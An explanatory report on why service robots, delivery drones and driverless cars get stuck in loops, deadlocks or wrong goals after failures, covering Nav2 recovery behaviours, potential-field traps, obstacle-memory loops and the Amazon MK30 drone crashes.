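# How service robots get stuck in loops or pursue the wrong goal after a failure

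## Service robots, their control software and the two kinds of failure

Service robots are machines that do useful work for people outside industrial manufacturing, such as delivering meals, cleaning floors, guarding car parks or guiding visitors. Many of their breakdowns stop the machine, as when a battery runs flat or a wheel jams. In two other kinds of failure, the robot keeps working. In a loop, it repeats the same sequence of actions without progress towards its task. With a confused objective, it pursues a goal, or a stage of its task, that no longer fits the situation. Either can follow a smaller failure, such as a blocked path or a lost radio link, and make it much worse.

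### What counts as a service robot

The current edition of ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), defines a service robot as a robot "in personal use or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". A robot must also have some autonomy, which a draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025) explains as the ability to perform intended tasks from "current state and sensing", without human intervention. However, the software can only estimate the current state.

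The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) points out that the 2012 edition of the vocabulary excluded industrial automation from the definition of a service robot, and that the 2021 edition dropped this limit. A cart in a car factory can therefore now count as a service robot. The older, narrower definition is better suited to failures among the public, because a city, unlike a factory, cannot train everyone who crosses a machine's path.

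The federation's statistics omit self-driving passenger vehicles, which it assigns to the car industry, and most drones. Driverless cars still belong in this report alongside delivery robots because the two use similar software and because regulators require more failure reports for driverless cars than for other robots. *OpenPodcar2* (2026), for example, describes a self-driving research vehicle that runs on Navigation2 (Nav2), an open-source package that also steers indoor robots. Commercial driverless-car firms write their own code, so the similarity is in how the software divides the work, and a fault found in one kind of machine does not necessarily occur in the other.

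The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a request to extend the order, gives the deadlines. Reports are due five days after a company learns of a crash involving a death, a hospital visit, a struck pedestrian, an airbag deployment or a tow-away. Reports of lesser crashes, such as those with damage likely to exceed $1,000, are due the following month. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must also report problems that don't involve a collision, including system failures, hard braking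 and "vehicle immobilizations", meaning cars that stop and stay stopped.

No federal agency collects the equivalent for pavement robots. An NHTSA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, 2026) that a slow machine travelling mostly on pavements is not a motor vehicle under the law, and referred complaints to state and local authorities. Some of these authorities require reports. Pennsylvania gives operators 24 hours to report an incident, and the District of Columbia Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023) require permit holders to describe collisions.

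### One delivery, layer by layer

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry a meal from a restaurant to a flat eight streets away. Its software works in layers, each of which passes results to the next. Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020) describe the layers of Nav2 in *The Marathon 2*. They tested Nav2 on two robots, which covered a total of 37.4 miles among students on a campus.

The robot first has to locate itself. Wheel counters, motion sensors and cameras each give an estimate of how far it has moved, and a statistical filter combines the estimates. Small errors add up, so a second program keeps many candidate positions on a stored map and favours those that fit the sensor readings. The result can still be wrong, because wheels slip on wet leaves and one doorway can look much like another. Every later layer of the software then works from the wrong position.

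Nav2 tracks obstacles in a costmap, a grid that scores each cell by how strongly the robot should avoid driving there. The stored map supplies the walls, and the sensors add whatever is in the way at the moment. Each obstacle is surrounded by a safety margin in which the scores fall with distance. The crucial setting is obstacle memory, which is how long the map keeps an obstacle that the sensors no longer detect. With a short memory, a bollard disappears from the map as soon as it leaves the camera's view, while a long memory keeps the pavement marked as blocked by a pedestrian who walked away a minute ago.

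A route planner then computes the shortest path through this map to the goal. Even a correctly computed route can be useless if someone has locked a gate since the map was made, or if the customer's address has the wrong coordinates. A lower-level controller uses local information to choose how fast to drive and how sharply to turn to follow the route and avoid obstacles. Its inputs include the robot's speed and nearby objects, and an error in either can make a safe movement look impossible or a bad one look safe.

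The software must also track whether the robot is fetching the meal, travelling or waiting at the door. For navigation tasks, Nav2 uses a behaviour tree, a branching checklist that the computer runs through repeatedly. Each item returns success, failure or still in progress, and the result decides which item comes next. In the tree that Macenski and colleagues used, the planner runs once a second. If it finds no path, the software clears old obstacles from the map. If the controller also fails, and clearing its local map does not help, the tree starts general recovery behaviours, which are scripted attempts to get the robot moving again. It clears all the maps, spins the robot on the spot, and finally waits for the obstruction to move. According to *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), a survey of this family of software, recovery behaviours resolve the vast majority of navigation errors.

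An item's status can be misleading. A spin may count as a success because the robot completed the turn, even though the path is still blocked. The tree then returns to the step that failed. To guard against this, a retry limit makes the robot do something else or call for help after a set number of failed attempts, and a progress monitor separately checks whether the robot is getting closer to finishing the task.

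When a fault occurs, the robot should carry out a fallback manoeuvre by itself, such as stopping, pulling over or landing. Driverless cars have the most explicit rules on this. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a text proposed in January of that year, calls the aim of the manoeuvre the minimal risk condition and describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The wording it replaced was "low-risk operating condition". A stopped car is usually at low risk, but not on a railway crossing. The robot can also detect a fault wrongly, for instance by treating mud on a lens as a broken camera.

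When the software cannot handle a situation, it may request remote assistance. In California's text, a remote assistant can give the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, while a remote driver, a separately defined role, steers and brakes from a distance. The assistant relies on what the robot transmits, so a delayed picture or a badly framed request can lead to advice that is already a few seconds out of date.

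Dispatch is the central software above all this, and it assigns tasks, destinations and waiting places to a fleet. California's definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints. The driving software may therefore do its whole task correctly while taking the vehicle to an address where nobody placed an order.

### Loop, deadlock, livelock

Repetition alone is no fault. A cleaning machine that passes three times over a dried stain, and lifts a little more of it each time, is persisting reasonably. The same machine is in a loop if it backs away from a chair leg, turns, and drives at the same leg again until the battery is empty. What separates the two is whether anything relevant changes between one attempt and the next. (Control code can produce such repetition without containing a programming mistake.)

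In a deadlock, two or more machines stand still because each is waiting for another to move. It makes sense for a robot to stop at a narrow doorway while a person walks through, because the person will soon be gone. But if a second robot stops on the far side, and both have been instructed to wait until the doorway is free of approaching traffic, they can wait indefinitely.

In a livelock, robots keep moving or reacting to one another, but none of them makes progress. The same thing happens when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two robots that repeatedly detect a possible collision and both retreat to yield.

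Researchers define "deadlock" and "livelock" in different ways. *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2021) uses "livelock" even for a single robot that can move but cannot complete its task. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024), which simulates aircraft, uses "deadlock" for two planes that keep reversing their headings and get nowhere, and "livelock" for two planes that circle a shared target without reaching it. It is simpler to classify these failures by what the machines do: in a loop, they repeat a sequence without progress; in deadlock, they stand waiting for each other; and in livelock, they keep reacting to each other without progress.

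All such definitions are hard to apply because they refer to an indefinite future, and nobody can watch a robot forever. For deadlocks, *Distributed motion coordination* suggests setting in advance a maximum time that a robot may spend in its emergency stop and treating any longer stop as a possible deadlock. If the limit is too short, the robot abandons waits that would have ended by themselves, but a longer limit lets a deadlocked robot block the pavement for longer.

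### Four sorts of confused objective

A loop is a pattern of actions, while a confused objective is a mismatch between a robot's goal and its situation. One robot can show both. Confused objectives fall into four types, depending on where the mismatch arises.

The easiest failure to imagine is a false state belief, which is a wrong estimate by the software of the robot's own situation. In a hypothetical example, a floor cleaner keeps driving back to the tap because its sensor reads "empty" when the water tank is full. Refilling would be the right goal if the tank were empty.

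A fallback manoeuvre can also begin in the wrong circumstances. For example, a pavement robot loses one camera halfway across a road and stops there, as its fault procedure requires. The robot's estimate of its situation may be accurate, but the designers wrote the rule for faults in general, and it does not suit the middle of a road.

A robot can also miss an instruction. For example, a customer cancels an order while the robot is in a lift without a signal, and the robot delivers the meal anyway. Someone watching the robot can't tell whether the message failed to arrive or was lost afterwards, when the software restarted or changed task.

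The last sort is a bad assignment from dispatch, such as when the central software sends twelve robots to wait at a charging point with room for two. Each robot may be working as designed, so an engineer who examines only one may find nothing to repair.

In all of these examples, the robot follows a rule whose conditions appear to be met, such as driving to the tap when the tank reads empty. "Confused" describes how this behaviour looks to a person who has information the software lacks, and it implies no mental state. Neither does "belief" in "false state belief", which is engineers' shorthand for a stored estimate. Words such as "panic" or "stubbornness" are more harmful because they seem to explain the behaviour without identifying anything a technician can fix, such as a faulty tank sensor or a retry limit that is too high.

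### What different records can establish

When a delivery robot drives in circles, its position estimate may be wrong, its map may still include an obstacle that is long gone, or dispatch may have sent it an odd order. All three look the same to an onlooker, so how much anyone can claim about the cause depends on the kind of record available.

| Kind of record | What it can establish about a cause | Main limit |
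|---|---|---|
| Theory | That a given rule must, or can, produce a loop under stated assumptions | Does not show that a particular robot met those assumptions |
| Investigation, including recall filings | Which fault led to which event, from data, wreckage and code | Covers few events, mostly serious ones; in a recall filing the manufacturer describes its own defect |
| Company statement | What the company gives as the cause | Outsiders can seldom check it |
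| Press report and video | That the behaviour happened, where, and what people saw | Shows movement, not the estimates or orders behind it |
| Deployment log | How often failures occurred, and what the software registered just before | Contains only what the operator chose to log |
| Bug study | That a fault existed in the code, and which repair removed it | Does not show how often robots in service meet the fault |
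| Experiment | That changing one thing changes the behaviour, with the rest held constant | The set-up may differ from the street |

Official crash reports need particular care because most are not investigations. A company must file with NHTSA whether or not it has verified the information or agrees with it, so first reports may be incomplete. The company can also ask the agency to keep the narrative confidential, and that is the field that would describe what the car did. NHTSA does not adjust the totals for miles driven, so a company with many reports may simply run many cars. The federal order requires reports only after a crash, so it does not cover a driverless car that circles a block for twenty minutes without hitting anything.

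California's new categories fill part of that gap. The state formerly counted disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system switched off. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders wanted reports of system failures instead, to avoid collecting many routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. The newer count should be more informative about faults, but it could miss cases where a robot pursues the wrong goal without any component failing, as the twelve robots at the charging point did.

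Much of the public record on pavement robots comes from residents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Chicago petition against the robots has drawn more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field. These entries can show where people encountered a problem and what it looked like from outside, but the operator keeps the sensor readings and dispatch orders that would explain it.

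## Why correct control code can repeat itself

Anyone who knows a robot's control rule and its situation can work out what the robot will do, even without an operator's data. In several ordinary situations, the robot will stop for good or repeat itself even though the code does exactly what its programmers intended. Each step makes sense given the information available at that moment, but the software never compares the current attempt with earlier ones.

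### A wall between the robot and its goal

The potential field is a steering method that became popular in the 1980s. The software treats the goal as a magnet that attracts the robot and every obstacle as one that repels it. It adds up these imaginary forces and steers in the direction of the total. In one common version, the attraction grows with the distance d to the goal, and an obstacle at distance r repels the robot only within a range r₀:

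attraction = k × d

repulsion = c × (1/r − 1/r₀) / r²

The constants k and c set the strength of each force. The forces move the robot as if it were rolling downhill through a landscape whose lowest point is the goal. A local minimum is a hollow higher up where the robot stops because the ground rises on every side.

Suppose k is 1, c is 10 and r₀ is 2 m. A wide, thin wall stands 5 m from the goal, and the robot approaches from the other side. When the robot is r metres from the wall, it is 5 + r metres from the goal.

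| Distance to the wall | Attraction | Repulsion | Direction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 7.0 | 0 | towards the wall |
| 1.5 m | 6.5 | 0.7 | towards the wall |
| 1 m | 6.0 | 5.0 | towards the wall |
| 0.9 m | 5.9 | 7.5 | away from the wall |

The robot stops about 0.96 m before the wall, where the forces balance (5 + r = 10(1/r − 1/2)/r²). A push to one side does not free it, because the wall repels it directly away while the goal still pulls it towards the middle. Even a robot that reaches the wall 3 m off centre slides back to the same spot, away from the end of the wall it could have driven round.

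The trap also occurs with other formulas. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) used an attraction of constant strength and still listed traps, and the "cyclic behavior" they cause, among the problems that affect every version of the method. A U-shaped obstacle is a typical trap. Doorways can also cause trouble because the two sides of the frame repel the robot, and their combined force points straight away from the opening.

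They also found that a robot can swing from side to side without being trapped. They switched off the ultrasonic sensors on their test robot, CARMEL, which weighed about 125 kg, and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so faulty readings cannot explain the results. In a wide corridor where one wall jutted out, CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly. In a narrow corridor, the same disturbance made it swing from side to side until it collided.

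For travel alongside a wall, Koren and Borenstein derived a condition for stable motion:

N × V × (τ + T) < 1

V is the robot's speed, τ the lag of its steering motor and T the time between updates. N is how sharply the commanded direction changes as the distance to the wall changes. CARMEL had a top speed of 0.8 m/s, a lag of 0.3 seconds and an update every 0.065 seconds, so N had to stay below about 3.4 radians per metre, or roughly 2 degrees of steering for each centimetre of change in distance to the wall. Doubling the speed would halve that limit. This is how a rule can pass its tests and then fail in service. Koren and Borenstein complained that most researchers worked in simulation and that others used robots too slow to show the problem.

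### What a global planner solves

Koren and Borenstein abandoned heuristic recovery, which uses rules of thumb to get out of a trap, because it was likely to produce inefficient paths. They added a global planner, which searches the whole known map for a route. The local steering program monitored the robot's path and called the planner when it detected a trap. A global planner can send the robot away from its goal for a while, for example along the wall and round the end. If the map is accurate and a route exists, a complete search will find it, and the robot will no longer get stuck 0.96 m from the wall. Koren and Borenstein later gave up potential fields altogether because of the swinging.

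However, that guarantee holds for one map at one moment. Service robots replan repeatedly as their sensors detect new obstacles, and each search may return a different route. Two routes of nearly equal length are enough to cause a loop. In *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, a forum post, a Nav2 maintainer describes robots that set off down one corridor, stop, turn round to take another of similar length, and then turn back again, a problem he had seen at several organisations. A tiny change in the robot's position or in the costmap can change which route the planner ranks first, so the planner switches routes before the robot has got far along either.

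Forum user stu00608 (2022) posted a video of a real robot stuck in this way at an intersection, with two symmetrical routes ahead. The planner ran ten times a second. A maintainer advised slower replanning or a different behaviour tree, and the user later reported that changing the tree had solved the problem. This result makes the explanation fairly convincing, though it is one user's account of one robot.

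The remedy in the forum post was to replan only every 15 seconds, unless a new obstacle blocked the current route. The developers soon shortened the interval to 10 seconds after further simulation. They meant to make this the standard behaviour, but Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* still describes a default tree that replans once a second. Under that tree, a robot close to the goal keeps its existing route as long as nothing blocks it, because small errors in the position estimate can otherwise produce new routes that send the robot round in unnecessary loops.

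### Two exits and a short memory

Another user in the same forum thread described a loop that can occur even when the routes are not equal. A robot finds a corridor blocked, replans and drives out. Once the obstacle is out of view, the planner may send the robot back into the same corridor. The loop is caused by how the robot remembers obstacles. A worked example shows when this happens, but it is an illustration and does not explain any reported incident.

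A robot has to leave a car park with two equally good exits, A and B, 120 m apart. It drives at 2 m/s and reaches A, the nearer one, where its sensors detect a closed barrier. The planner then sends it to B. After 20 seconds, the robot deletes the barrier from its map because its sensors have not detected it since. The robot is now 40 m from A and 80 m from B. The map shows both exits as open and A is closer, so the planner sends the robot back. It reaches A 20 seconds later and detects the barrier again. The cycle repeats every 40 seconds for as long as the barrier stays closed.

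To put this generally, let v be the speed, m the memory and D the distance between the exits. When the blockage disappears from the map, the robot is v × m from A and D − v × m from B. It turns back if A is closer:

v × m < D − v × m, which means v × m < D/2

The robot loops if its speed times how long its memory lasts is less than half the distance between the exits. Here that product is 40 m, and half the distance is 60 m. If the memory lasted more than 30 seconds, the robot would pass the halfway point and go on to B.

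Sensor range changes the calculation slightly. If the robot can detect the barrier from 10 m away, it turns round there, and its memory of the barrier starts to run out only then. When the barrier disappears from the map, the robot is 50 m from A, which is still too close. A sensor range of 25 m would break the loop.

A memory of 20 seconds is realistic. *On Use of the Spatio-Temporal Voxel Layer* (Macenski, 2018) presents a map layer in which obstacles expire after a set time. It recommends 5 to 45 seconds for the large map used in route planning and 1 to 15 seconds for the smaller map around the robot. Even with the 45-second setting, a robot moving at 2 m/s can loop between exits more than 180 m apart. Slower robots can loop between closer exits because they cover less ground before the obstacle expires. At 0.5 m/s with a 20-second memory, the exits need only be more than 20 m apart.

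Designers have good reasons to let obstacles expire. In his slides, Macenski complains that the older layer could keep data from weeks earlier and that moving obstacles left trails across the map. He worked on robots in shops, where an aisle blocked by a trolley will probably be clear by the time the robot returns. He argued that removing obstacles from the map in areas outside the robot's view is acceptable because the robot can't know what is there. That is reasonable for a trolley, but a locked gate will still be locked after 20 seconds.

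One forum user wanted the robot to change routes only if the new one was at least 10 to 15 per cent better. This would stop a robot from switching back and forth between two nearly equal corridors, but it would not help in the car park, where the route to A is half as long as the route to B when the robot turns. Slower replanning might help, depending on the timing. If the planner runs every 15 seconds from the turn at A, its first run after the barrier expires comes at 30 seconds, when the two exits are equally far away. If it runs every 10 seconds, one run falls just as the barrier expires, and the loop may continue. A more dependable repair would be to store "exit A was blocked" separately from the obstacle map and keep that entry until the robot has tried B.

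### Retries that start over

A retry limit can end a loop of repeated failures only if the failure count carries over from one attempt to the next.

Nav2's limit works through a building block with two branches. As Nav2's *RecoveryNode* page defines it, the software tries the first branch, and if that fails it runs the second, a recovery. If the recovery succeeds, it tries the first branch again, up to a set number of retries. In the default tree the main limit is six. The recoveries come in rotation:

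1. clear both obstacle maps
2. turn 90 degrees on the spot
3. wait 5 seconds
4. back up 30 cm

If every recovery completes but none frees the robot, the software clears the maps and turns the robot once more, then gives up after its seventh navigation attempt. Before each recovery, the tree also checks the error code to see whether a recovery could help.

Nav2 belongs to the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source toolkit whose first generation handled this differently. The navigation program in that generation, move_base, works through a list of recovery behaviours and gives up when it reaches the end. According to the source code published by ROS, the program returns to the top of the list when the problem appears to be over. One valid plan is enough for this after a planning failure, as is one valid speed command after a steering failure. If the recovery was triggered because the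 robot had barely moved for some time, a slight movement is enough.

Even with correct control code, a robot can get stuck in an endless loop if, for example, a low box blocks the only corridor and the robot's sensors detect it from only some angles.

1. The sensors detect the box, and the planner finds no route.
2. The software runs its recovery behaviours in order until one of them removes the box from the map.
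3. The planner finds a route straight through the box. Because this counts as a valid plan, the software returns to the top of its list.
4. The robot moves forward, the sensors detect the box again, and the planner fails as before.

The program never reaches the end of its list of recoveries, so it never gives up. The same thing happens after slight movement if the check for stuck robots triggered the recovery. In an early release of ROS, this check was off unless the user set a time limit, and moving half a metre was enough to pass it, so a robot could shuffle half a metre back and forth and get a fresh set of recoveries each time. A related program, Move Base Flex, also restarts its recovery behaviours after enough movement. Its developers evidently knew about this kind of loop, because they noted in a comment in its ROS code that a lower-level check misses oscillations caused by plans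 that fail quickly and repeatedly.

Nav2 closed part of this gap. In *recovery_node.cpp*, which enforces the retry limit, movement does not affect the retry count. The count returns to zero when the first branch succeeds, when the block reports failure, or when another part of the software halts it. But the planner has its own smaller block inside the tree, with one retry, and every successful plan restores that retry. The planner can therefore fail, clear the map and succeed again any number of times without using any of the main block's six retries. Because the main count also resets after a final failure, the robot gets all its retries back if dispatch sends the same destination again.

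A retry limit does not help when nothing fails, and in the car park every plan succeeds and every speed command is valid. The progress monitor does not catch the loop either, because it does not measure the distance to the goal. Nav2's *simple_progress_checker.cpp* only requires the robot to move more than half a metre from its last reference point, in any direction, within 10 seconds. A robot driving between two exits at 2 m/s passes this test. A variant, *PoseProgressChecker*, also accepts a turn of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, so a robot that spins on the spot can pass too. Both checkers can detect a jammed wheel, but they miss loops in which the robot keeps moving enough to meet these thresholds.

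A robot can repeat a movement when two correct components use different criteria for when it is complete. In *Infinite loop when calling path_finished_callback*, a forum thread started by ejalaa12 about the open-source dispatch system Open-RMF for mixed robot fleets, a second user reported that robots waiting for work kept turning needlessly on the spot. A developer reproduced the problem and found that the planner's tolerance was smaller than the simulated robot's. The robot stopped once it was within its own tolerance, but the planner then sent another correction. Setting the planner's tolerance to 5 cm stopped the turning in simulation and on the user's real robots, which is strong evidence that the mismatch was the cause.

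The same thread also describes a repetition that was not a fault. The original poster saw that an idle robot kept receiving the same order, with two waypoints in the same place. The developers explained that the waypoints were 30 seconds apart in time, so the order meant "wait here for 30 seconds". Repeating it kept the robot in the traffic schedule so that it could make way for others. Someone who saw only the message log could reasonably suspect a loop.

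### Two robots with the same rule

Rules that work for a robot on its own can fail when two robots meet. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and both follow the rule "if another robot blocks the way, back up one metre, wait three seconds and try again". Both back up, wait and drive forward until they block each other again, and this cycle repeats in what is called a livelock. If the rule is instead "wait until the way is clear", neither robot moves, which is a deadlock.

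If two robots start in mirror-image positions, run the same rule at the same pace and receive mirror-image sensor readings, their positions must remain mirror images at every later step. One robot can pass only if the other does something different, and the rule never produces a difference. In practice, sensor noise and small timing errors disturb the symmetry, but this helps only if the disturbance is large enough for one robot to get through before the other moves back into its way.

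Priorities remove the symmetry. If each robot has a unique number and the lower number always goes first, the robot with the higher number backs out and the other drives on. This works only if the robots can exchange their numbers and the one that yields has somewhere to go. A robot with a high number could also wait a very long time at a busy junction as robots with lower numbers keep arriving.

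Random delays can break the symmetry without ranking the robots. Suppose each robot waits one, two, three or four seconds, chosen at random, and a difference of one second is enough for the first to pass. They pick the same number one time in four, so the chance of five ties in a row is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The loop will almost certainly end, but not necessarily by any fixed time. The choices must also be independent. Two robots whose random-number generators started from the same value could pick identical delays every time and never leave the loop.

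A central traffic system can settle the matter without either method. *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* (alex-roba, 2025) describes two tools. A mutex group is an area that only one robot may hold at a time. A holding point is a place where one robot can pull aside to let another pass, and marking these points can make negotiation between robots about ten times faster. If a robot breaks down while holding a mutex group, it keeps its hold even after an operator takes it out of service. This protects it from other robots, but none of them can enter the area until a person releases it by hand.

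### The freezing robot problem

People are harder to plan around than robots because no dispatch system tells them where to wait. One result is what *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a safe path usually exists.

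The obvious explanation is that a planner's predictions of where people will be become less certain the further ahead they extend. Suppose two people stand 3 m apart and a robot must stay at least half a metre from anywhere they might be. If the radius of each person's possible positions grows by 0.4 m for every second of prediction, the planner treats the gap between them as closed from 2.5 seconds ahead. A robot that needs four seconds to reach the gap will therefore have no permitted path through it, even if both people stay where they are.

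Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of people's paths do not solve the problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's 2013 doctoral thesis, gives the example of people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even if the robot knows each person's path perfectly, it has no gap to pass through, so it has to go round the whole group. A human pedestrian would keep walking, and the others would make room. The planner misses this option because it predicts each person's path separately, as if people would do the same thing whether or not a robot was coming. In one cafeteria run, the robot drove into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

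The proposed remedy is to predict the movements of the people and the robot together. Trautman's model, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot. It then gives a low probability to combinations in which two paths come too close. In the combinations that remain likely, the people and the robot each give way a little, and the robot follows its own part of them. A later version also considers several possible destinations for each person.

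Trautman tested the method in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy hours, with 488 runs in all. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the version with several destinations performed about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used reactive method, which chooses among the currently possible speeds and turns, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

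These results support the claim that cooperation matters, at least in that hall, where overhead cameras tracked the diners. A delivery robot on a pavement has no such view. The method also depends on people making room, and a child looking the other way may not. The robot therefore still needs a separate safety stop, which can make it freeze again in a dense enough crowd.

### Why another robot cannot just take over

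When a robot is stuck, Open-RMF can give its queued tasks to another robot, and this works well. But in the thread that alex-roba started, the developers explain that they have found no generally sound way to move a task that a robot has already begun.

If a delivery robot breaks down after picking up a meal, a second robot could collect another meal from the restaurant or wait beside the first until somebody moves the meal across. The right choice depends on whether the item can be replaced and whether a person is available to help. A robot can fetch another bottle of water, for example, but not another copy of a medical sample. If the software simply restarts the delivery, the second robot will go to collect something that is no longer there, so the attempt to fix the first robot's failure will have given the second robot the wrong goal.

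The difficulty grows quickly with longer tasks. If a robot must collect three items, and each may still be on the shelf, on the broken robot or already moved by hand, there are 27 possible situations. The developers leave the company that installs the system to decide what should happen at each stage, or to offer the operator a choice.

In the meantime, an operator usually has to step in. They take the robot out of service, move its queued tasks to other robots, and switch off its idle behaviours. Otherwise, Open-RMF keeps sending the idle robot to charge or park, which makes no sense if it has a broken wheel. The operator then cancels the current task, and the robot stops wherever it is, which the original poster pointed out could be in the middle of traffic. A developer replied that pausing nearby robots would be right in some places and wrong in others, so the system does not do it by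 default.

### From a possible loop to an actual one

These arguments show that a loop or a standstill can occur under stated conditions, but they do not prove that it caused a given incident. An investigator can use them to decide what to check. In the car park example, a full cycle lasts twice as long as the robot remembers an obstacle, whatever its speed or the distance between the exits. If the logs show that the robot turned back each time its memory of a blockage expired, and lengthening that memory ends the loop, the explanation is probably right. Without those logs, a robot that returns every 40 seconds could equally be receiving alternating orders from dispatch.

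## Delivery drone crashes and what investigators found

Drones usually record their own flights, so a crash often leaves a log that can show what went wrong. In the United States, Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident, according to the NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. The agency's final reports state a "probable cause". Its drone reports can be very short, and they rely on information from the operator, but they explain several crashes in which software acted on a wrong estimate.

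### Two shutdowns in four minutes

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 has six propellers, takes off vertically and then cruises like a plane. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article published in Claims Journal, reconstructs the day partly from NTSB documents. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. While landing, it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

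RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* quotes an NTSB statement to the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The software treated the wrong altitude as a landing and switched off the motors.

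Stopping the rotors is correct on the ground, where spinning blades can injure someone or tip the drone over. At 66 m, it leaves almost no time for a correction, because the drone hits the ground in about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance. The software was carrying out the final step of a normal landing because it had wrongly registered that the drone was on the ground, although the Bloomberg article calls the crashes "robot suicide".

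Comparing a new altitude reading with earlier ones can catch some errors of this kind. If a drone descends at no more than 5 m/s, it needs at least 13 seconds to land from 66 m, so a sudden reading of zero must be wrong. Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how its altitude systems work, so outsiders can't tell whether the MK30 ran such a check, or whether the false altitude changed slowly enough to pass it.

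### The dispute over rain

According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the wrong altitude came from the drones' lidar sensors, which the update had made more prone to errors in rain. A lidar measures height by timing the echo of a laser pulse. From 66 m up, the echo from the ground takes about 0.44 microseconds. A raindrop half a metre below the sensor can send back a faint echo in less than a hundredth of that time, and if the software mistakes this echo for the ground's, it will calculate a height of half a metre. DroneDJ says the update made the sensors more sensitive, which would fit this explanation, but its article mostly retells Bloomberg's.

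Accounts differ on whether it rained. Bloomberg reports that the drones flew through light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause does not mention rain either. The accounts may conflict because accident records often take their weather from a nearby station, which can miss a light shower, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

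Amazon acknowledged a similar weakness in early 2025, while the MK30 was out of service. It wrote that dust around Phoenix could interfere with sensor readings and, in "extremely rare cases", produce inaccurate altitude data. Small particles in the air are therefore a plausible source of false readings. However, the official findings include only the faulty altitude after the update, not rain as its trigger.

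Amazon had stopped deliveries in January 2025 to upgrade the software. The company said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause, Daleo reported in *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the updates, including changes to altitude sensing, in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

Both drones crashed during a test, which is where faults in new software ought to show up. A British drone crashed in similar circumstances at White Waltham airfield in Berkshire, according to an account reprinted by CHIRP (2025), a British programme for aviation safety reports. During a flight to validate an update to the control software, the drone climbed, veered left and hit two parked light aircraft. The operator's own investigation found that the software had commanded too much thrust. Test crashes like these don't show how often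 drones in regular service fail.

### The missing squat switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked these backup switches and that they might have prevented the crashes. One of them said the MK27's navigation system confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors agreed. None of this comes from the NTSB, whose finding of probable cause covers only the update, the altitude and the loss of power.

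At 66 m, both prongs would have been fully extended. If the rule worked as described, their two signals would have overridden the lidar's one, and the motors would have kept running, which supports the sources' argument.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed the design.

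This objection is partly right, because switches can also fail. If mud jams both prongs in the pushed-in position after one landing, they will outvote a correct lidar on the next flight. On long grass the prongs may not push in at all, and the propellers will keep turning. The switches may also be less useful on the MK30, which drops its packages from about 13 feet up, than on the MK27, which Amazon designed to be able to land in customers' gardens. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested this as a possible reason for removing them. But the MK30 still has to land at its base, and both drones were descending when they crashed.

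After the crashes, Amazon said it now used multiple sensor inputs so that one faulty lidar reading could not cause an accident. That is close to the principle behind the old rule, but it does not settle whether a physical switch would be better than another electronic sensor.

### Why three sensors can be wrong together

Voting works very well when the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong with probability p. The chance that one particular pair is wrong while the third sensor is right is p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three are wrong is p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

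3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 1 in 3,400. A single sensor would be wrong 1 time in 100.

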